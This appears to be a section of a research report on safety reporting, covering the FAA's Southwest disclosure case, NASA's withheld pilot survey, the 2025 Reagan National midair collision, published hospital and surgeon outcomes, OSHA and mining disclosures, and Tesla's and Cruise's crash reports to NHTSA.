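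Two other FAA inspectors objected. One had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance since 2003, and in 2006 he began urging the FAA to review the airline's whole system. After he spoke up about the missed checks, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him. According to the FAA office's manager, the principal inspector indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. The FAA took the accused inspector off oversight duties for five months while it investigated the complaint, which nobody substantiated. The principal inspector admitted letting the aircraft fly and merely moved to another FAA office.

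The FAA's internal reviews had found by April 2007 that the principal inspector was complicit, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. The two inspectors sought whistleblower protection, and in February 2008 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee asked the auditors to investigate. The auditors blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA office and the airline. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the auditors, the committee and the US Office of Special Counsel all found evidence that people using the FAA's joint programmes with airlines often lacked the integrity these programmes depended on.

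The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million. From May 2008 it required an FAA office manager to approve each disclosure and a senior airline official to sign it. It also began writing a rule to bar former inspectors, for two years, from dealing with the FAA on behalf of an airline they had inspected, and agreed to alert regional managers to overdue inspections. But it refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors between offices, citing cost and disruption to families. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General had also wanted an independent body to investigate employees' safety concerns. The FAA offered a new internal reporting system instead, which the Inspector General's office called unacceptable.

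This was a clear abuse of a disclosure programme, and passengers could have died because of it. The waiver of penalties contributed more than confidentiality did, since the regulator knew about the missed checks from the second day. Publicity still made a difference, because the FAA began the system-wide reviews that its inspector had wanted since 2006 only after the details of the disclosure became public.

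The changes did not fix the FAA's oversight of Southwest. In 2020 the same auditors found that the airline had made more than 150,000 flights on aircraft that didn't meet safety standards, according to AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'* (2020). A later internal FAA investigation found mismanagement and weak oversight in the office responsible for Southwest, even though its management had changed over the years. Neither finding shows that the disclosure programme was again to blame.

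### The survey that NASA would not release

ASRS can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because nobody knows what share of pilots report. NASA designed the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service to measure how often hazards occurred. Interviewers telephoned randomly chosen pilots and asked how many bird strikes, near collisions and other events they had experienced in recent weeks. Between April 2001 and December 2004 they surveyed 29,882 pilots, including 25,105 in the airline survey, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). The project cost about $11 million.

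NASA published no results. The Associated Press asked for the data for more than a year, and NASA gave its final refusal in 2007. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008), NASA wrote that releasing the data could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the airlines.

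At a House hearing on 31 October, NASA's head, Michael Griffin, disowned that wording and promised to release what he could. He said NASA had other reasons for refusing. The law required the agency to protect confidential commercial information that people had volunteered, and researchers' descriptions of the data had suggested that it contained some (Griffin (2007), in *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*). He also wanted to keep pilots anonymous.

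The commercial reason looks weak. Committee staff could not find anyone at NASA or its contractor, Battelle, who could identify the commercially sensitive information, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2007). NASA also had no record of the industry objecting to release. As for public confidence, anyone could already read vivid accounts of near misses in the ASRS database.

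NASA's promise of confidentiality to the pilots was a better reason to withhold the data, because the agency would need their trust again. But Battelle said it had removed identifying details within 24 hours of each interview. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford professor who helped design the survey, said that someone could work out a pilot's identity in only a "very small number of cases", and that NASA could easily remove the details that made this possible (Insurance Journal (2007)). The pilots' union still opposed releasing the raw data, although it favoured analysing them.

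NASA put more than 16,000 pages of hard-to-read data on its website on New Year's Eve, according to SpaceNews. NASA had grouped the interviews by year, so nobody could see seasonal patterns or test whether a new procedure had changed anything. It had also left out how many flights each pilot's answers covered, and replaced unusually high counts with lower ones. A second release in September 2008 restored much of this information, but split each pilot's answers across more than 100 files that researchers could not link. The National Research Council thought NASA had rushed the editing because it had never planned for a public release.

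It is unclear whether the survey contained a known danger. An unnamed source in a news report carried by AviationPros said that pilots' answers gave totals at least double those in other official data for bird strikes, runway incursions and near collisions in flight. Griffin confirmed that early estimates for many events were much higher than those from sources such as ASRS. He added that nobody had validated the method, and that some results, such as those for engine failures, gave reason to doubt it.

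Later reviews mostly supported his caution about the numbers. The National Research Council found that many answers were implausibly large and that the sample contained too many pilots of wide-body aircraft. It recommended against using the public data to estimate how often safety events happened, though its committee never saw the original data. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2009) rated the survey's design more favourably but found that nobody had ever fully analysed the results. It noted that other agencies have ways of giving suitable researchers access to sensitive data without making the data public.

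NASA stated in writing that public confidence was a reason for secrecy. The evidence that NASA hid a real danger is much weaker. The secrecy certainly stopped outside statisticians from finding the survey's faults while NASA could still have corrected them, or from showing that some of the alarming numbers were right.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airliner, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

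The board found that several reporting systems already held accounts of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. It also examined radar data.

| Source | Close calls found | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports (ASAP) | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a shared industry programme; the FAA's air traffic arm had limited access |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic arm and the shared programme |
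| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic arm and the shared programme |
| ASRS reports | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |
| Radar records of flights on Routes 1 and 4 | 348 within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic arm |

The shared programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data from airlines and other operators after a contractor removes identifying details. Its analysts counted 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these were presumably routine, because controllers near the airport often let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight.

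That practice helps to explain why the FAA missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, according to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The reviewers looked mostly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't normally search the voluntary reports. The FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, and it didn't use its radar records to track close encounters until after the crash.

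The controllers at the airport understood the problem better. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that their superiors didn't explain why they hadn't adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

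Everyone else had only some of the information. PSA received the shared programme's data three to six months late and could not see the radar records. The Army didn't take part in the programme or ask the FAA for data, and its helicopter pilots in the area had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

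Confidentiality contributed to this. The programme for matching pilots' reports with controllers' reports covered 35 airlines but no military operators, and even the accident investigators received only summaries of the protected reports. But a pilot had described a close call with a helicopter at Reagan, and suggested better separation, in an ASRS report of April 2024. The ASRS database is public, so the FAA could have read the report without a new disclosure law. Price (2026) also reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, so some of them may have needed more protection.

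The pattern looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. The 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 about the airport, and airliners there received automatic instructions to climb or descend away from other traffic less often than the national average. But the comparison with the national average is misleading, because the equipment suppresses those instructions below 900 feet and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

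The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its data and act on warnings among the causes, and poor data sharing as a contributing factor. The board recommended that:

- the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations;
- the FAA tell everyone involved in a near collision promptly, while the relevant data still exist; and
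- the Department of Transportation's inspector general audit data sharing at every air traffic control facility and publish the results.

The public database is the most interesting of these proposals because the FAA could use radar records to show which airports have the most close encounters without breaking a promise of confidentiality to pilots. European law avoids comparing safety performance because organisations might then withhold reports, but radar records don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Some of the board's 50 recommendations were still open in July 2026, when Homendy said all of them must be implemented.

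### Would enforcement have found more?

The FAA defends its disclosure programmes by arguing that they reveal problems it might otherwise miss. The Southwest case partly supports this. The FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and it had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years. It learned of the missed fuselage checks because Southwest told it. Under a harsher programme, the airline might have inspected its aircraft without telling the FAA.

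But an FAA inspector had been asking for a proper review, and if the agency had listened to him, it might have found the missed checks without offering anyone a waiver. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General thought the FAA relied on disclosures too heavily and should verify that airlines had fixed the cause, but it did not want to abolish the programme. That position is much easier to defend than abolishing the programme or simply trusting it.

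Radar at Reagan detected far more close encounters than people reported, whether or not the law required them to report. But the reports described problems that radar could not show. Controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, and pilots described not receiving warnings. Investigators later found both problems in the crash.

These cases can't show how often confidential programmes hide danger, because officials investigated them only after a whistleblower, a journalist or a crash had drawn attention to them. When a disclosure leads an airline to fix a fault quietly, Congress doesn't hold a hearing. The auditors said only that the FAA could not be sure Southwest's problems were unique. A reliable survey of pilots could have shown how many events the reporting systems were missing, but NASA's survey was unfortunately neither properly checked nor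 continued.

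## What do organisations do when their safety record is published under their name?

In 2007 NASA refused to release its survey of pilots, partly because it thought the results might hurt the airlines' business. Other bodies have published safety records under organisations' names despite that risk, and researchers have studied how hospitals, factories and mines reacted. An organisation can respond by becoming safer, but it can also make its figures look better by turning away risky cases, classifying events differently or no longer reporting them.

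### Wisconsin's hospital ratings

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care around Madison, Wisconsin, rated 24 local hospitals on deaths and complications. Its report listed the best performers first and reached the public through the local newspaper, employers' mailings and libraries. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the occasion for an experiment, randomly assigning the state's other 98 general hospitals to get either a private report on their own performance or no report. This let them separate the effect of publicity from the effect of hospitals learning their own results.

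About nine months later, they surveyed managers at the 115 hospitals with usable data. In obstetrics, where scores varied most, the named hospitals were doing an average of 3.4 out of seven possible kinds of improvement work. Hospitals with a private report averaged 2.5, and those with no report averaged 2.0.

The gap was much wider among hospitals with poor obstetric scores. Heavy bleeding after birth was a major cause of those scores, and 88% of the low scorers named publicly were working to reduce it. Only 27% of the low scorers given a private report were doing so, although they knew just as much about their own performance. Among low scorers with no report, 9% were.

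Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked whether results improved too. Eight of the named hospitals started with worse obstetric scores than expected, and two years later only one still had them. About two-thirds of the 15 low scorers with private reports were still worse than expected, as were almost as many of the 12 with no report. Poor scores are partly bad luck, so they tend to improve by themselves, but that should have helped all three groups.

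The evidence that publication improves results is weaker than the evidence that it increases effort. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much the scores varied, hospitals that received private reports improved about as much as those named publicly, and both groups did better than hospitals with no report. The named hospitals improved more than the private-report group only when the analysis excluded one large hospital, the only named one whose rating got worse. The named hospitals also weren't chosen at random, and the Alliance's earlier campaigns may have made them more ready to respond.

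Patients' choices had little to do with the hospitals' response. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift towards the better hospitals. Most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. But people who had come across the report were better at naming the poor performers, and managers at the hospitals named in the report expected it to affect their public image. Concern for reputation is therefore the most likely reason the hospitals acted.

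Managers at the Wisconsin hospitals named in published safety data thought less of the data than managers at hospitals that weren't named, and those with the worst scores thought least of it. Stafford Hospital's managers reacted the same way to its published death rate, but the Wisconsin hospitals worked to improve despite their complaints.

### New York's heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. A study by Hannan and colleagues found that mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, and that both strong and weak performers improved (described in Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*).

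A falling death rate after surgery can mean that surgeons are operating better, or that they are operating on people who were less likely to die. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tried to separate these explanations in *Is More Information Better?*. They followed elderly Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, including those who had no surgery, so that surgeons' choice of patients would not affect who was counted. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which in 1992 introduced a report card like New York's, with the changes in other states.

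Bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients.

Outcomes worsened for sicker patients. Among those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The researchers found a significant rise in mortality among these patients when they assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, but not when they assumed 1991.

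Hannan and Dranove could both be right, because Hannan's figures cover only people who had surgery. Report cards may have improved operations while leaving some very ill people without surgery. Dranove and colleagues also found that very ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which was a benefit, but they concluded that report cards did more harm than good in the short run. That conclusion depends on other states being a fair guide to what would have happened in New York and Pennsylvania without report cards. The harm to sicker patients still appeared when the comparison used only three nearby states. The data end in 1994, so they can't show whether surgeons adjusted later.

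Heart surgeons have admitted in surveys to being selective about the patients they accept. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for a severely ill patient. New York published the results of bypasses but not of aortic repairs, and in a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, 66% of the state's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in someone at equal risk.

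Adjusting for patients' illness is supposed to prevent this, but a surgeon can see risks that the state's formula leaves out. Suppose a surgeon does 100 routine bypasses a year, and the formula correctly predicts three deaths. She then accepts 10 very ill patients. She expects three of them to die, but the formula counts only some of their problems and predicts one death. If she is right, her record will show six deaths where the state expected four, so she will look 50% worse than average even though she is no less skilled. She can avoid this by turning the 10 patients away.

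### Stents, shock and bowel cancer

Later studies found similar caution about stenting, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked heart artery from the inside. In *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) studied Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 2002 and 2010. They compared 49,660 in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published results, with 48,142 in nearby states that did not, according to the American College of Cardiology's 2012 article of the same title.

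Patients in the publishing states were significantly less likely to get the procedure, according to the college's news report, *How Does Public Reporting of PCI Data Impact Procedure Rates?* (2012). The gap was especially large for high-risk patients, such as those whose hearts had stopped or could no longer pump enough blood. In Massachusetts, the only one of the three to start publishing during the decade, use of the procedure fell afterwards. Overall, heart attack patients in the publishing states were no less likely to die within 30 days.

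It isn't clear how much going without treatment harmed patients. Some may have been too ill to benefit, in which case doctors were right not to treat them. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* (2019) covers patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood. In states that published results, these patients were less likely to get a mechanical pump and more likely to die in hospital. But among those whose shock followed a heart attack, the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

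Death rates are a poor measure of how well cardiologists perform stenting. Deaths after the procedure rarely result directly from a complication of it and mostly reflect how ill the patient already was, according to *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (2024). A cardiologist can therefore lower their published death rate more by turning away the sickest patients than by improving technique. Some states have stopped including heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock in the published rates, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors there became less reluctant to treat them.

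England's experience with bowel cancer surgery was different. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covered 111,431 people diagnosed between 2011 and 2015, before and after the publication of named surgeons' death rates. The study tracked patients from diagnosis rather than surgery, so it could have detected surgeons turning people away. It found no evidence of that or of manipulated data, and deaths after planned operations fell substantially, according to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018).

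This is good evidence that publishing surgeons' death rates under their names doesn't always frighten them, but weaker evidence that publication saved lives. The study had no comparison group of surgeons whose results stayed private, and the quality of the data may have changed over the period, as LSHTM's *No evidence of ‘gaming’ following publication of patient death rates* acknowledges.

Reviews of the medical research suggest that public reporting has some benefit. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) says that earlier reviews found mostly positive effects and perhaps fewer deaths, but that the underlying studies differ so much that the average is hard to interpret. Most of the studies concern heart patients in North America, and some found no effect. One study in the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016) found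 that mortality in Cleveland, which ran a well-known scheme in the 1990s, fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. Leivaditis and colleagues (August 2026) also report modest improvements, with risk aversion as the best-documented side effect, but they did not formally assess the quality of the studies.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The most striking effects come from outside medicine. In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. The releases named the employer and its violations, and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

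*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares the effects of OSHA penalties just above and just below the threshold for a press release, mainly on neighbouring workplaces. Employers on either side of the threshold should be much alike, and OSHA had not announced it, so they couldn't easily aim to stay below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). An inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by only 28% to 48%, according to research cited in an earlier draft, Johnson (2017).

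Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is uncertain, but even 40 would be a large gain for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016.

Serious injuries seem to have fallen too. The draft measured them by counting inspections that followed a death or another very serious accident, and there were fewer near the publicised workplaces. Such accidents are difficult to hide, so employers probably did more than tidy up for inspectors.

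Johnson found that press releases led to improvement only where unions were strong. He thinks employers feared what their workers would do with the information. If the main reason had been that employers expected more inspections, the press releases should have worked everywhere. The effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers, according to slides from a talk (Johnson, 2022). Customers may matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

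### Mine records that were already public

American mining companies have to report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes them on its website along with its inspectors' citations. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made publicly traded ones repeat this information in their financial reports. They also had to tell investors promptly about any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards.

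Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* The sample included 151 owners subject to the new rule, and the 11% is the fall in citations per hour of inspection, so it doesn't simply reflect fewer inspections (Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*).

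The law made no new information public, so the improvement must have come from putting the facts where investors would see them. When a danger order appeared in a company's financial filing as well as on the government website, mutual funds cut their holdings in the company more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website.

### What makes publicity work

Hibbard and colleagues thought a report had to circulate widely, make the best and worst performers obvious, and leave organisations expecting another one. The Alliance never published a second report, but the hospitals didn't know it wouldn't. The workplace and mining studies suggest that a report also needs readers with some power over the organisation. In Wisconsin that power was diffuse and came mostly from a hospital's concern for its standing in its town, whereas unions and investors could impose costs directly.

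Organisations also have to be able to improve what the report measures. The Commonwealth Fund reported that when another Wisconsin scheme published the performance of doctors' practices, the practices improved in many areas but could act on only some of the measures.

A ranked list puts the most pressure on the organisations at the bottom, but it can make differences due to chance look meaningful, as Leivaditis and colleagues point out. This matters most for individual surgeons, who may do too few operations for anyone to tell whether poor results reflect chance or skill. They also have the strongest incentive to refuse patients, because one or two deaths can move a surgeon a long way down the list.

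### Who produces the record?

These studies cover records of very different kinds, and an organisation has much more control over some of them than others.

| Published record | Who produces it | How it could improve without anyone being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at workplaces and mines | Government inspectors | Firms fix what inspectors look for and neglect other hazards |
| Deaths after bypass surgery | Hospitals, under state rules | Surgeons turn away very ill patients |
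| Complications in Wisconsin hospitals | Hospitals, whose discharge records outsiders then analyse | Staff code complications differently |
| Injuries at mines | Mine operators | Operators leave injuries out |

The strongest evidence that publicity improves safety comes from inspectors' findings, which don't depend on a factory reporting its own violations. Deaths after surgery are nearly as hard to conceal, which may be why surgeons changed which patients they operated on instead of altering their records.

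Organisations can reclassify cases more easily when they supply the details themselves. When Hibbard and colleagues asked managers at the named hospitals how their scores would improve, 62% mentioned real work on quality, but 15% expected better scores only because of changes in coding. In Britain, the share of hospital deaths recorded under palliative care rose sharply between 2006 and 2013. *Using a National Representative Sample* treats this as an example of gaming. A hospital that records more patients as already dying can raise its expected number of deaths, which makes its published death rate look better. Some of the increase may have been legitimate, since hospitals were also expanding palliative care and may have been correcting old records.

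When only the organisation knows that something happened, the greatest danger is that it will stay silent. Suppose a hospital that had been missing half of the harm to its patients, as the American hospitals described earlier did, started noticing all of it. If the count were published under its name, the hospital would look twice as dangerous as an equally safe one that still missed half. AI developers that disclose their own systems' failures face the same problem.

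None of the studies above tests whether publishing names makes organisations report less, and they offer only thin, indirect evidence on the point. The mining study comes closest. Its injury counts come from the operators, so some of the 13% fall could be under-reporting. But inspectors' citations fell by nearly as much, and hiding injuries would not explain the loss of productivity. The study also does not compare public records with secret ones, because all the mines' injury records were public throughout.

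Some European countries kept aviation reports out of even a closed repository because they feared comparison. Minnesota's hospitals, however, have continued to report hundreds of events a year under their own names, though nobody knows how many more they would report anonymously.

Researchers could settle this by comparing reports with an independent count, such as a review of medical records or radar data, before and after an authority starts publishing names. If the reports fell and the independent count didn't, publicity would be suppressing reports. Until then, it is safer to publish named findings from inspectors, registries and instruments than from voluntary staff reports. Where the law requires organisations to report on themselves and an authority publishes the results, someone needs to check a sample of the underlying records. Otherwise, the organisations that report most honestly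 will appear to have the worst safety records.

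## How much do confidentiality claims remove from mandatory reports?

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It publishes the reports every month under the companies' names, but a company can ask it to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, meaning commercial or technical information that the company wants to keep from the public. Tesla has done this with the description of almost every crash involving its driver assistance systems. NHTSA's staff can still read these descriptions, which are withheld from everyone outside the government.

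### The crash order and its three exceptions

The Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must supervise it throughout. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. A crash can be reportable if either kind was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

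NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports pointed out that a tow alone no longer triggers this requirement for driver assistance systems. It still does for automated driving systems. Less serious robotaxi crashes go into monthly reports.

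Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields on the form, but these are the fields most likely to explain a crash: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened.

NHTSA left the order unchanged in 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) rejected requests to collect near misses, mileage and independently verified data, mostly because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to seek changes to the three exceptions.

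### From a ticked box to a court case

A confidentiality claim can go through four stages:

1. The company ticks a box beside the field. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the specific words it wants withheld. It sends NHTSA's chief counsel a letter giving its reasons, a certificate, and both full and redacted copies.
2. If the company has filed its request properly, NHTSA keeps the information confidential until the chief counsel rules, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The company can ask for reconsideration if it loses.
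3. Anyone can request the missing text under the Freedom of Information Act. NHTSA can refuse under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government has obtained from someone else.
4. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue, in which case a judge decides afresh whether the exemption applies. A company can also sue to stop a release.

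Delay benefits the company at every stage. Officials also have a personal reason to be careful, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and they face no similar risk if they withhold too much.

In May 2026, NHTSA answered complaints about redactions by saying that federal law prevents it from giving confidential business information even to state governments. But the vehicle safety statute also lets the transport secretary publish confidential information when necessary to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries. So NHTSA probably has more freedom to disclose than it suggested.

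### How Argus Leader changed the test

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through food stamps. At the time, most courts followed a 1974 ruling that treated a company's information as confidential if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. A trial judge found that releasing the figures would not cause substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to release them.

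A supermarket trade group won its appeal to the Supreme Court in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. The court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

This makes Tesla's claims easier to defend. Under the old test, Tesla would have had to explain how a rival could profit from knowing why a car stopped on a freeway, and it would have counted against Tesla that rivals publish such accounts themselves. The main question now is how Tesla treats its own information. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee harm to a protected interest before they withhold anything, but courts have disagreed about whether the loss of privacy is enough harm.

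NHTSA has used the same ruling, *Argus Leader*, to keep the rest of the form public. It cites the ruling in the order and warns companies that it intends to publish everything outside the three fields and "is providing no assurance to you to the contrary".

### What Tesla withholds and other companies publish

Tesla files about 85% of all driver assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the electric vehicle site Electrek. Tesla withholds all three fields in virtually all of its reports.

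| Reports | Narratives withheld |
|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance | 99.9% |
| GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota driver assistance | Essentially none |
| Tesla robotaxis | All of them until 2026, when Tesla released 17 |
| Waymo, Zoox and other robotaxis | None in full, though some details are masked |

NHTSA has noted that several companies claimed confidentiality for the three fields. But Tesla hides far more than any other company that reports many crashes.

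The 85% figure doesn't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous. Lambert thinks Tesla drivers use driver assistance for more miles than other carmakers' customers do, and Tesla's cars send back data that reveal crashes quickly. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another when federal investigators contacted it a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford's crash narratives are public, but they cover only the crashes it learns about.

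In October 2025, a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Tesla's public reports give the speed as zero and confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but redactions conceal whether the software braked, the car broke down or the driver stopped it.

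Electrek connected these reports to named crashes by comparing their city, month, time and car model with local news stories. It has since matched another report to a crash in which a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes. Matching reports this way is slow, and it can establish that a system was on but not what the system did.

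Without the version field, researchers can't tell whether an update made crashes more common. Without the field on design conditions, they can't count how often people use the system where it wasn't designed to work. Without narratives, they can't separate crashes the software caused from those in which someone else ran into the Tesla.

Even with complete narratives, the reports would not provide a crash rate, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage. Tesla publishes its own safety statistics, but they count a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it. Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected to that method in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) and asked why NHTSA allows the redactions when it appears to have the power to reject them.

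### What 17 robotaxi narratives revealed

In 2026 Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims for all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla had argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could judge its progress.

Much of the disclosed information was favourable to Tesla. In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a robotaxi that was stopped or barely moving. In several others, a robotaxi hit an object while driving itself, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch and a wooden pole. In two, a remote human operator took over a stationary car and drove it into a metal fence or a construction barricade.

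Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes by November, including five under remote operators, according to a blog analysis of the federal data, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). All five reports list the automated system as engaged, and in two of them Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the driver field, so only the narrative showed that a person was driving. Without the narratives, readers would have blamed the software for crashes that a human caused, and would have missed that Tesla's remote operators were a hazard.

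Published crash narratives can also show that a company was not at fault. In October 2026, a Waymo passenger in Atlanta went to hospital after a crash. A table of injuries would omit the circumstances. In Waymo's account, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, its car had stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street, and the truck's trailer scraped it. Waymo masked only the day and the street names. In the first data, from 2022, Tesla had redacted all 273 of its descriptions, while Honda's showed that its driver assistance did not appear to have been a factor in any of its crashes, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022).

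The three-field limit applies only to the crash form. Companies can claim confidentiality for much more when they answer NHTSA's follow-up questions. Tesla answered questions about its robotaxi service in the summer of 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version of the answers existed. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks confidentiality for everything the company had marked in a submission about eight reported incidents.

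### Cruise left out the worst part

A redaction at least reveals that something is missing. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, did something worse.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

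Cruise tried to show officials the video, but a poor internet connection may have kept some of them from seeing all of it, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

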